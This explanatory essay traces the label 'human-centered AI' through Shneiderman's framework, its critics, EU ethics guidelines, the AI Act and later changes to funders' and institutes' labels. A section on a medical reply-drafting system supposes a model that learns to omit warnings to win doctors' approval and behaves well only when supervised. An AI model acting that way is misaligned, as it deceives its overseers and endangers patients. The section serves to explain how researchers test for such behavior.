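| System | Automation | Human control | Reason |
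|---|---|---|---|
| Phone camera | High | High | It adjusts focus and exposure while the user composes the picture |
| Airbag | High | Low | Nobody has time to decide whether to inflate it |
| Piano | Low | High | People play it to develop and enjoy a skill |

Mousetraps and land mines are low on both.

Shneiderman also describes four ways to give a hospital patient morphine:

- Low automation and low control: a drip delivers a fixed amount.
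- High automation and low control: a machine chooses the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels.
- Low automation and high control: the patient squeezes a trigger for more, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes helps to prevent an overdose.
- High automation and high control: the patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine sets a safe dose using sensors and the patient's medical details. It also explains why there is a limit, and a control center watches over hundreds of the devices.

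Shneiderman recommends the last design for complex tasks that designers don't yet understand well, but not for every task. He also warns against extremes of automation and human control. By his account, Boeing left an automated flight-control system out of the 737 MAX's manual and did not train pilots to override it, because the system's designers believed it could not fail. A car that gives its driver complete control, on the other hand, will start even when the driver is drunk. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent restatement of the framework, calls these dangers over-automation and over-control.

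The two axes can be separate because a task contains many decisions. In photography, for example, the photographer chooses what the picture shows while the camera sets the aperture. The trade-off remains for any single decision. If the photographer taps the screen to set the focus, the camera no longer sets it. Shneiderman's point is about dividing a task well, which a designer can easily overlook when a whole system gets a single number. Sheridan and two colleagues had partly addressed this in 2000 by splitting automation into four stages, from gathering information to carrying out an action.

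Placing a particular system on the grid is harder. Shneiderman lists anti-lock brakes among devices with low human control, but later includes them in examples meant to combine high control with high automation. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, places an "intelligent teammate" that keeps interrupting a writer low on both axes, though it could equally count as highly automated. Shneiderman listed objective measures of control and autonomy as a subject for future research. His version of "human-centered" defines a clearer problem than Stanford's, but designers still can't use the grid to agree on which of two systems is better.

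Shneiderman's practical advice was that interfaces should continuously show what the system is working on, acknowledge each action and make actions easy to reverse. He noted that many of these principles already appeared in company guidelines such as Apple's. This part of the work looks like relabelling, although applying the principles to AI products was still useful if their developers had been ignoring them.

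Companies used similar language without necessarily accepting the two axes. Google's People + AI Guidebook, in the version Shneiderman read, told designers to "assess automation vs. augmentation" and to balance automation against user control, though it said the two could work together. Microsoft's 18 guidelines included explaining why a system did what it did. IBM's 2022 definition, quoted in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025), describes a discipline that aims to "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities". The definition also includes human control, transparency, fairness and privacy. Shneiderman approved of much of IBM's earlier design advice but questioned its suggestion that a system should "endear itself to the user".

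### What researchers put under the label

By 2023 enough researchers used the phrase for others to start mapping what they meant. Capel and Brereton (2023) reviewed peer-reviewed work that explicitly mentioned "human-centered artificial intelligence", "human-centered machine learning" or a variation of either. Wang and colleagues give the names of the four clusters they found:

- Explainable and interpretable AI.
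- Approaches to designing and evaluating AI.
- Human teaming with AI.
- Ethical AI.

Capel and Brereton described ethical AI as an emerging area, whereas other clusters were already established. The cluster on teaming is one of the main areas of research under the "human-centered AI" label, but Shneiderman, the label's most prominent advocate, insists that computers are not teammates or collaborators.

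Selecting papers by phrase can show how people use the phrase, but not whether it names distinct work, because this method leaves out anyone doing the same work under another name. If two teams ran almost identical experiments on explaining a model's decisions, only the team that wrote "human-centered" would be included. Such overlap is probably common. *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal for a discussion group at CHI, the field's main conference, acknowledged that research communities may use different terms for similar topics.

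The choice of databases also affects what a review finds. *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* selected 14 studies, conducted between 2018 and 2023, from 1,035 retrieved from PubMed, ScienceDirect and IEEE Xplore. Health was one of the main fields of application, which is unsurprising because PubMed is a medical database and none of the three belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes CHI papers.

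A map of published papers also leaves out what developers and users think. Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023) studied both groups in *Where is the human in human-centered AI?* because they were unsure whether existing principles and practices shifted attention from technology to people.

Researchers could evidently organize around the label without agreeing on a definition. According to HCI International's *Open Access White Paper* (2023), Shneiderman initiated a paper on six "grand challenges" for human-centered AI, and Ozlem Garibay and Brent Winslow led the work. HCI International sponsored the process through special sessions and a workshop at its 2021 and 2022 conferences. Experientia's *Toward best practices for human-centered machine learning*, a summary of an article by Stevie Chancellor, reports that the neighboring field of human-centered machine learning also has no unifying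 guidelines on what "human-centered" means.

### Criticisms of the phrase

Guest, a cognitive scientist, argues that AI can't be anything other than human-centered. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a machine or algorithm appears to do some human thinking, which makes an abacus and an alarm clock AI. People are always part of such a relationship, whether as users, as hidden workers or as the model for what the machine imitates. The useful question is then what the machine does to human thinking, and Guest gives three possible answers:

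- Enhancement is beneficial. An abacus does nothing without a skilled user, and learning to use one improves mental arithmetic.
- Replacement is neutral. An adult who uses a calculator still knows how to add.
- Displacement is harmful. A child who uses a calculator before learning arithmetic may never learn it properly.

This conclusion follows almost directly from such a wide definition of AI. But designers who call a system human-centered usually mean that it serves people well, and a system can involve people without doing that. Guest's categories also restore much of the distinction the phrase was meant to make, since IBM too promised to enhance abilities and not displace them. The goal may still be meaningful even though the argument shows that "human-centered" is a poor name for it.

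Guest classifies essay-writing language models, image generators and companion chatbots as displacement. The calculator example suggests that the classification should depend on the user, because the same device affects a child and an adult differently. A doctor with 20 years of experience who checks an AI-drafted letter may be closer to the adult with the calculator, although a letter is much harder to check than a sum.

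The point about hidden workers is more damaging. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI relied partly on outsourced workers in Kenya to label toxic language for a tool that detects harmful output. A designer could spend years studying ChatGPT's users and making the product pleasant and controllable without learning that those workers existed.

Another critique, from 2024, examined 20 texts and drew on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who thought that the modern idea of "the human" was a recent invention and might not last. It argued that advocates of human-centered AI are attacking a position no one holds, because nobody calls their own work "machine-centered". It also objected that ranking some values as more human than others requires a fixed idea of human nature, and that advocates blame people for biased AI but then propose more human involvement as the remedy. Finally, it argued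 that companies can endorse the label because it demands so little of them.

The objection about an imaginary opponent works better against the general slogan than against Shneiderman, since the ten-level scale is a real and influential example of the view he rejects. The objection about bias isn't conclusive either. The people who check a decision need not share the prejudices of the people who produced the data, so checking could help if the checkers catch errors. The complaint about companies is the strongest, because IBM's definition doesn't specify how much control or transparency a product must provide.

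The same critique counted at least 27 universities with a center promoting human-centered AI, and it included Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as one of these centers. People outside the two fields evidently saw the labels as synonyms.

Other critics focus on power. *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) objects that promises to "empower" users assume that those users have already given up the choice to refuse AI. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) uses the philosopher Hannah Arendt's work to argue that discussions of human-centered AI should consider political life.

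Wang and colleagues propose "social-centered" AI as a complement to human-centered AI. They argue that AI developers test how a system treats individual users and assume that society will then be fine. Their examples include RLHF and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior before release. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, but Wang and colleagues found that its documentation contained much less about effects on society than about improving the model for individual users.

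A social-centered study would last longer, include people who never use the system, and rely partly on ethnography, the close observation of people in their ordinary settings. At a college, researchers might ask which students know how to use ChatGPT well for homework, which are more likely to get caught, and how teachers change their courses in response.

This proposal adds methods that could find different problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they are criticizing one common interpretation of "human-centered", not every use of the phrase. They cite James Landay, of Stanford's institute, who wants AI to be centered on users, communities and society. They also reject adding up benefits and harms into one total, because a technology may help one group and hurt another. That is reasonable, but it means "social-centered" doesn't provide a single standard for comparing systems either.

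### How defenders reply

Defenders of the label accept much of the criticism that it is vague. Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2025), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, say that human-centered AI has a strong conceptual basis but lacks practical methods. They compare it with human-centered design in the 1980s, which also lacked methods at first and developed them through practice. They searched the literature from 2018 onward, selected 125 works, and condensed many overlapping principles into eight, including human control, safety, accountability and sustainability.

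They then arranged the work in a hierarchy, in which a broad goal leads to principles, then to guidelines for a particular field, and then to requirements that a team can measure. For example, "human control" might become "a doctor can discard the draft with one click". This is more useful than a slogan because a product can fail the requirement, but another team could start from the same principle and write a much easier one.

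Another reply is that AI needs new methods. Xu points out that a washing machine follows fixed rules and waits for instructions, while an AI system may behave unpredictably and start actions itself. Xu therefore accepts AI as a potential collaborator, provided people lead and make the final decision. Shneiderman thinks designers who stop treating computers as partners are more likely to build tools that improve what people can do, and that clear human responsibility also helps. Some later writers combine the two views. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training schoolteachers, uses Shneiderman's axes to support human-AI collaboration while noting that he resists calling AI a partner.

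Explainable AI provides better evidence that the approach changes technical work. Researchers had developed many algorithms for explaining what a model does. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes how studies of users help developers choose an algorithm that answers users' questions, reveal pitfalls in existing methods and inform new ones. For example, a list of the ten variables that most affected a loan decision may be accurate but useless to an applicant who wants to know what to change. Liao and Varshney also use the phrase "human-compatible XAI". They may have borrowed the adjective from Berkeley or arrived at it independently, but they apply it to research that isn't about assistance games.

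### Testing a system that drafts medical advice

A medical example shows how this tradition differs from alignment research. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients, and a doctor approves each reply before it goes out. A patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The model drafts a reply calling ibuprofen safe, without warning that it can raise blood pressure and that taking it with lisinopril can harm the kidneys.

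A human-computer interaction researcher would study the doctor and the software together, and might measure three things:

- User control: whether the doctor can see which parts of the patient's record the draft used, change the draft easily, or discard it and start again.
- Error recovery: how long the doctor takes to notice and fix a mistake, and how quickly the clinic can correct a reply that has already gone out.
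- Appropriate reliance: whether the doctor accepts good drafts and rejects bad ones.

To measure reliance, the researcher could plant errors in 10 of 100 drafts. A doctor who approves all 100 works quickly and might report the highest satisfaction in a survey, but sends bad advice to ten patients. A doctor who rewrites all 100 avoids the planted errors but gains nothing from the software. A doctor who approves 85 of the 90 good drafts and catches 8 of the 10 bad ones is using the software fairly well, though two patients still get bad advice.

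An alignment researcher would want to know what goal the model had learned. The developer might have trained it on doctors' approvals. Doctors usually approve good advice, but busy doctors may also prefer short, confident replies, so training could reward leaving out a warning that would make the doctor stop and check the record. The researcher would look for cases where the reply most likely to win approval is not the best one for the patient, and see which the model writes.

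The researcher would also test how the model behaves when nobody appears to be watching. One way is to give it the same messages twice, first with a note that a doctor will review the reply and then with one saying the reply will go straight to the patient. If the warnings disappear in the second set, the good behavior depended on supervision. If they don't, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model might have detected the test.

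A system could easily pass one set of tests and fail the other. The clinic's screen for editing drafts might be excellent, while the model that writes them has learned to please doctors. Or the model might reliably include the right warnings, while the software hides them behind a button that nobody presses.

Both kinds of research are concerned with the doctor's judgment. In the off-switch game, the value of deferring to a person depended on how often that person made mistakes. The test with planted errors estimates that rate directly, and the doctor in the example misses 20% of bad drafts. The estimate also matters for training, because a developer who trains the model on the doctor's approvals will reward the errors the doctor missed. Human-computer interaction researchers know how to test when reviewers stop catching errors, which researchers working on scalable oversight need to know.

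If the clinic's managers notice that drafting saves time and cut the time allowed for each reply from four minutes to one, the doctor may no longer catch 8 errors out of 10. The longer workplace studies that Wang and colleagues recommend might reveal this, but a usability test at the old pace or a test of the model alone would not.

Such measurements also need real doctors. *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?* (Rogers, Churchill and colleagues, 2026) outlines a CHI panel on how generative AI is affecting the field. It describes a company that offers user research with simulated participants, and reports that many participants in online studies use AI to answer the questions. More than 400 qualitative researchers signed a letter opposing the use of generative AI in one method of interpreting interviews. A simulated doctor may approve and reject drafts believably, but the clinic needs to know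 how often its own doctors overlook a missing warning at the end of a long shift.

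## "Human-centric AI" in European Union policy and research calls

The European Union made "human-centric AI" part of a plan to compete with the United States and China. Officials hoped people would prefer AI they could trust, and that European companies would supply it. The EU appointed an expert group, published ethics guidelines, funded research and eventually passed a law under this label.

### From a strategy to a set of guidelines

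In April 2018 the European Commission published an AI strategy with three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* how the third aim led to the EU's ethics guidelines. Governments and nonprofits were already publishing many sets of AI principles, including the 23 Asilomar principles, and the Commission thought companies working across the single market needed one European set. In June 2018 it appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from 28 countries.

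The group published a draft that December, and more than 500 people commented on it. The final version came out on April 8, 2019. As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarizes it, trustworthy AI should be:

- Lawful: it complies with all applicable laws.
- Ethical: it respects ethical principles and values.
- Robust: it works reliably, both technically and in its social setting.

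The group derived seven requirements from four principles: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". Suppose a city uses AI to flag welfare claims for possible fraud. The requirements might mean the following:

- Human agency and oversight: a caseworker can overrule a flag.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, resists attack and has a fallback plan if it fails.
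- Privacy and data governance: the city protects claimants' records and checks their quality.
- Transparency: staff can trace and explain how the system reached a result.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system doesn't single out immigrants unfairly.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the city considers whether people in need will stop applying.
- Accountability: auditors can inspect the system, and a wrongly accused claimant can get redress.

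A checklist then turned each requirement into questions for developers. Companies could use it or ignore it, because the guidelines were voluntary.

Oversight and robustness are the requirements closest to alignment research, but engineers had worked on both for decades. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, does not present the requirements as new. The group's task was to turn existing principles into practical steps, so that adopting them would not become an "empty PR-exercise".

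### How "human-centric" relates to "trustworthy"

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) defines both "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI. A human-centric approach makes human values the primary consideration, and its purpose in developing AI is to increase people's well-being. The glossary warns against treating AI as "a means in itself", presumably meaning an end in itself. To be trustworthy, a system must respect rights and values and work reliably.

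Officials used "human-centric" and "trustworthy" together without clearly distinguishing them. The draft listed making AI human-centric as a step toward making it trustworthy. The European Commission describes the final document as a human-centric approach with seven requirements for trustworthiness. The Commission titled its own policy paper of the same day "Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence"; that paper is the subject of *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019).

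Trust also had a commercial purpose. The group argued in its draft that people would be slow to adopt AI they didn't trust, and that ethics could help Europe develop "a unique brand of AI". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, told Forschung & Lehre in 2021 that Europe had already lost parts of the technology race. He said ethically trustworthy products could be the selling point that helped it catch up, and he thought this basic idea was exactly right.

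He had been much ruder about the term itself. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces parts of an April 2019 opinion piece in which he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that good, robust AI will make an unethical company better at behaving unethically. This objection is stronger against the phrase than against the group's definition, which also covered the people and organizations behind a system. But a company that sells "trustworthy AI" still invites customers to judge the product rather than the company.

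### The dispute over red lines

The expert group had 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, according to Metzinger (2019), a set of slides for a European Parliament event. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. Counting lobbying associations as industry raises the industry total to 26, half the group, according to *No red lines* by the journalists Klöver and Fanta. They add that the software company SAP effectively had three representatives: its own AI expert, the trade association Digitaleurope and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

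Most of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from Metzinger, as reported by Klöver and Fanta. He said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and proposed limits on:

- research on autonomous weapons
- citizen scoring, as practiced in China
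- automatic identification of people by facial recognition
- AI systems that conceal what they are.

Industry members then pushed to delete the term from the whole document, Metzinger said. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version, which instead discusses "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh and document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC, another member, gave a similar account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

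The draft supports part of this story. By December 2018, before the public had commented, all four subjects appeared under the milder heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". According to a note, members had not agreed on how far these uses raised concerns, and the list might be shortened. The passage on autonomous weapons included the point that they could reduce collateral damage. The draft does not show who asked for the changes. Metzinger and Pachl were also on the same side of the argument, and one of the two people who drew up the red lines worked for a company.

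Another respectable argument for leaving out red lines is that voluntary guidelines can't forbid anything. The digital rights group Access Now, which had a member in the expert group, wanted the Commission itself to set the red lines. Its *Laying down the law on AI* called for enforceable law and warned that trustworthy AI could become "an empty brand name". Access Now also complained that businesses had a majority in the expert group, which slightly overstates industry's share.

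### The section on long-term risks

The draft's section on "potential longer-term concerns" named artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. According to a footnote, such an intelligence "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The 2015 research priorities had included a similar problem. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence thought these scenarios might be very unlikely but could cause very great harm. It recommended investing resources to reduce uncertainty about them.

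A note above the section called it "highly controversial" within the group. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The article quotes neither of them and gives no detailed reasons for the threat. Smuha confirms the disagreement without naming anyone. She calls artificial general intelligence the most blatant example of conflicting opinions, both in the group and in the public consultation.

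The final guidelines keep a short paragraph saying that long-term concerns deserve consideration and regular assessment, so Klöver and Fanta overstate slightly when they write that the section on these concerns "disappeared completely", leaving a hint in a footnote. The examples moved to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. The final text drops the explanation of how a system might lose alignment and the recommendation to invest in studying the problem. Losing the recommendation was probably worse for researchers, since the EU was about to pay for a great deal of AI research.

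People who worried about advanced AI took part in the process. Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, was one of the group's 52 members. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded, says in *EU ethics guidelines published* that two of its people also advised the group. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström worked with Metzinger on text that didn't reach the final version.

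They did worse in Brussels than in Puerto Rico, although both projects used broad, agreeable language. One likely reason is that the Future of Life Institute chose its own guests and wrote its own program, while the Commission had picked members to represent different interests, and a few determined opponents could threaten the whole document.

The two disputes also had different opponents. Metzinger blamed industry for removing the red lines, but the people reported to have threatened to leave over long-term risks were prominent in AI ethics. Their threat looks like boundary work because it concerned which questions serious people in the field should discuss. It also fits the division between AI ethics and AI safety that Roytburg and Miller describe. The "human-centric" label had brought both sides into the group but had not resolved their disagreements.

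### "Ethics washing"

Metzinger called what he had seen "ethics washing", which he defined as organizing ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He didn't coin the term, which had already appeared in the full title of Wagner's 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger also applied it to universities, warning in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) that technology companies were paying for academic ethics research to create an illusion of action.

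Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. In his slides, he proposed spending an eighth of the planned investment on a European ethics hub and a network across the universities. He represented European universities in the group, so he was also asking for money and authority for his own profession.

The group recommended 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission ignored the idea. The Commission also published its February 2020 white paper on AI without waiting for the group's final results, and members had to read about it in the press. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists in the group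 had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* lists six minimum conditions for taking an ethics initiative seriously, and the expert group did fairly well on several of them. It consulted outsiders and published how it had dealt with their comments. It based its principles on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and stated in the draft that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation. It did much worse on independent oversight, because developers assessed themselves. Whether the guidelines would replace regulation or prepare for it depended on what the Commission did next.

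### HumanE-AI-Net

The label reached researchers through calls for proposals. The EU's Horizon 2020 research program funded networks of AI research centers under a topic called ICT-48. One of them, HumanE-AI-Net, started in September 2020 with €12 million and 53 partners in 21 countries (Urban, *HumanE-AI-Net*, 2020). The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence led the network, and the partners included Airbus, SAP, Philips and Thales.

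According to *Making artificial intelligence human-centric*, from the EU's research project database CORDIS, the project aimed to develop "a truly Human Centric brand of European AI". The expert group had also used the word "brand". The researchers planned to combine AI with human-computer interaction, cognitive science and social science to build systems that could "understand" people.

Although the project's total funding was large, each partner's share was small. An equal split would have given each partner about €226,000, or €57,000 a year over the project's four years. Central European University lists its share as €100,000. As with the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, these amounts were probably too small to redirect many established researchers.

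The partners organized much of the research as "micro-projects", in which two or more of them worked together for one to four months to produce a specific output, such as a paper or a dataset. CORDIS reports nearly 70 micro-projects and 82 publications from the first 18 months. HumanE-AI-Net openly accepted existing research, unlike the Future of Life Institute, and CORDIS says that partners were encouraged to include activities they already had outside the project. This is a sensible way to get 53 organizations working together quickly, but it makes it almost impossible to tell new work from relabelled work.

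The results were varied and often practical. CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration* describes augmented reality glasses that show pancreatic surgeons where a tumor is, a method of estimating air pollution without expensive roadside sensors, tools against disinformation, and a chatbot that helps migrants with official forms. The surgical glasses fit the idea of human-AI collaboration well, but an environmental agency could have funded the pollution project without the "human-centric" label.

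The researchers also expanded their definition of trustworthiness from systems that only meet technical specifications to systems that people "feel they understand and are comfortable trusting". This accounts for users, whom technical specifications can leave out, but it blurs Shneiderman's distinction between trusted and trustworthy systems. For example, a migrant might feel comfortable trusting a chatbot that confidently gives them the wrong deadline.

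None of these CORDIS descriptions mentions alignment or loss of control, but they are short and leave out most of the publications, so some of the papers may well have dealt with either subject. The project's goals also overlapped with value learning. Its leaders wanted AI that can identify what a person needs at any given moment and that leaves people in control, which is roughly what an assistance game describes mathematically. Stuart Russell took part in one of the project's roundtables, and Yoshua Bengio and Shneiderman spoke at its 2021 course on human-centered AI.

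The network's most lasting effect may be on recruitment, because a conference can keep people working on a subject for much longer than a four-month micro-project. In 2022, the network and a Dutch research center started an annual conference on "hybrid human-artificial intelligence". The fourth was due to take place in Pisa in June 2025, after the grant had ended. Paul Lukowicz, the project's coordinator, argued that scientific communities are usually defined by where they publish and meet.

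### The "HUMAN" calls

Horizon Europe, the research program that followed Horizon 2020, files many of its AI calls under the code "HUMAN". One of them, CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, invited proposals for more networks like HumanE-AI-Net. Its description uses the word "human" only in the code numbers of other calls, and doesn't use "trustworthy" at all. The stated reason for the spending is Europe's "open strategic autonomy" in critical technology.

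The call asked for basic research to make AI more accurate, robust, verifiable and adaptable, and for systems that degrade gracefully, getting worse gradually instead of failing all at once. It also asked for guarantees about how systems function and perform. Formal verification was one of the Future of Life Institute's four headings in 2015, and a researcher in that field could have applied fairly easily. The description doesn't mention alignment, loss of control or how people would correct a very capable system.

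It didn't rule those subjects out either, and a proposal on safe shutdown might have fitted under guarantees. But the networks had to test their progress on data or uses that reflected a demonstrated need. By the end they had to reach "technology readiness levels" 4 to 5, which roughly means a prototype that works in a laboratory or a realistic setting. Those conditions favored applied work, such as a tool for inspecting factory parts, over theorems about machines that don't exist yet. Established centers also had an advantage, since a network could pass on at most a fifth of its money to outside groups, in amounts of up to €60,000.

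Other EU projects show how freely researchers could interpret the theme. CORDIS's *Hybrid Human-AI Decision Support for Enhanced Human Empowerment in Dynamic Situations* lists methods for explaining AI decisions, which directly concern people working with machines. The project's publications on CORDIS also include a paper on predicting defects in printed circuit boards. Another project, listed on CORDIS as *Artificial intelligence for better opportunities and scientific progress*, has both "trustworthy" and "human-centric" in the rest of its long title.

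### What German experts thought of the label

In *Trustworthy AI*, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2023) examined whether any of this changed how people developed AI in Germany. They held 19 interviews with 16 AI experts between October 2021 and March 2022 and studied policy papers, websites and research. They concluded that trustworthy AI was mainly "a politically driven discourse" and that its consequences for developing and using AI were largely unresolved.

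One interviewee said that AI research involves many start-ups and large companies that want to earn money, so ethics "comes from the outside". Another complained that lawyers in Brussels were writing rules for AI systems without knowing what an AI system was. The researchers also found that companies saw trustworthy AI as hard to implement, and that people applying AI often couldn't see how the principles related to their work. A 2022 report by the German government's commission of experts on research and innovation never used the words "trustworthy" or "ethical" in connection with AI.

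Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski also doubted that the label was distinctively European. Canada's 2017 AI strategy had already emphasized ethics, and a 2021 Chinese white paper included trustworthiness, traceability and fairness. Such similarities would make the label a weak selling point. Still, they credited the European debate with raising awareness of AI's legal and ethical problems, and thought the EU had gone further than its rivals.

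The study is useful but provides limited evidence on its own. It doesn't report how many of the 16 experts held each view, and it mixes the interviews with other evidence. All the experts were German, and four were retired professors from the country's first generation of AI researchers. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out and the EU passed its AI law. They focused more on the development and use of AI than on academic research, so they provide little evidence about whether grants like HumanE-AI-Net's changed what professors studied.

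### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The best evidence that the label mattered is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Its first article lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its aims, and its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles. The European Commission had said that the seven requirements were guiding its legislation. Although the Commission was describing the influence of its own advisers, the text of the law supports this claim.

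Most of the subjects that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to put behind red lines came back in the law, usually with exceptions:

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Banned when it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
| Facial recognition | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions |
| AI in disguise | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI unless it is obvious |
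| Autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the law excludes military uses |

This counts against the strongest version of the ethics-washing charge, that the guidelines would replace regulation. Access Now had predicted in 2019 that basing the principles on fundamental rights would make it easier to turn them into law, which seems to have been right. The charge of delay is harder to dismiss, since five years passed between the guidelines and the Act. But laws on new technology are often slow to pass, and nobody has shown that this one would have come sooner without the guidelines.

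The label's contribution is also uncertain. The 2018 strategy already called for a legal framework, consumer and rights groups were asking for one, and the EU regulates medical devices and toys without calling them human-centric. The expert group probably had more effect on the law's vocabulary and priorities than on whether the law came to exist.

The law could also affect research. In 2023 the nonprofit LAION, together with leading German research institutes, scientists and business representatives, warned the European Parliament that uniform rules could hinder open-source AI and leave European research behind. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski quote the warning as an example of the view that regulation hampers innovation. The final Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research.

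Alignment returned to EU policy through the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of the most capable of these models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble mentions problems of control related to alignment with human intent. The Commission's original proposal had not covered general-purpose AI. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski attribute the change to ChatGPT's arrival, which made lawmakers reconsider a bill already well advanced.

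## Institutes and funders that changed their labels, 2023 to 2026

If a label influences research, the research should change when an organization takes a new label or drops an old one. Several institutes and funders changed their labels between 2023 and 2026, but this allows only a rough test, because organizations rarely change only their name. A new government, budget or strategy usually arrives around the same time, and is often the reason for the new name. Comparing dates helps a little, because a new name can't have caused a change that came before it.

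### "Safe" in a government grant call

In February 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) added a label instead of replacing one when it put "safe" in the title of a grant call. The call offered $20 million over two years, while NSF's 2015 letter on self-monitoring AI had offered no dedicated funding. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) names as partners Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the program, a quarter of the advertised total.

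A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a delivery drone or a large language model. Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the assumptions it depended on, and explain how they would check it with mathematics or experiments. For a drone, this might mean showing that it never flies within two meters of a person as long as the wind stays below a certain speed. NSF's examples of bad behavior included overconfident predictions and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is an alignment problem, though NSF didn't call it that.

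NSF also listed work it would not fund:

- applying existing machine learning methods without dealing with safety
- making a system safer mainly by making it more accurate
- securing a system against adversaries.

These exclusions made relabelling harder. A team with a slightly better pedestrian detector could not win a grant by pointing out that better detection prevents collisions. "Safe" did better here than "beneficial" had in 2015 on the three questions that separate a research program from branding, because every team had to define a standard that its own system could fail. But each team wrote its own standard, so their systems were not necessarily comparable.

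NSF announced the first $10.9 million in awards later in 2023. According to ExecutiveGov, the money went to 11 projects. The awards averaged about $990,000, roughly eight times the median award in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. Some of the NSF projects worked on algorithms that take safety into account as they learn, and on using formal specifications to guide reinforcement learning. Another award under the partnership went to researchers who test their methods on small self-driving cars, according to its abstract on Grant Engine, a site for people seeking grants.

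Engineers who study control and verification would recognize most of this as their own field. The grants were large enough to move some of them toward learned systems, so there was probably some selection. It is impossible to say how much of that selection was due to the word, because the word, the money and the exclusions were introduced together. Project titles don't help separate these effects, since NSF required every title to begin with the program's initials.

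### From safety to security in the UK

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to eWeek, the institute's stated goal was to explore "all the risks", starting with social harms. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's official announcement, changed the AI Security Institute's stated remit. Ministers said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute was also dropping AI-fueled disinformation, but the announcement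 doesn't mention that.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programs, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. So, at least officially, the government moved its work on bias rather than dropping it.

It is less clear that the institute's own work changed much. Kyle said in the announcement that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Both had an interest in reassuring staff and allies, but if they were right, the new name mostly described existing work more accurately, and the institute had little research on bias to lose. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the social effects of AI and often criticizes the industry, saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn toward military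 uses. In his letter, Kyle described the institute as continuing to work with partners across government, which suggests that some of these ties predated the new name.

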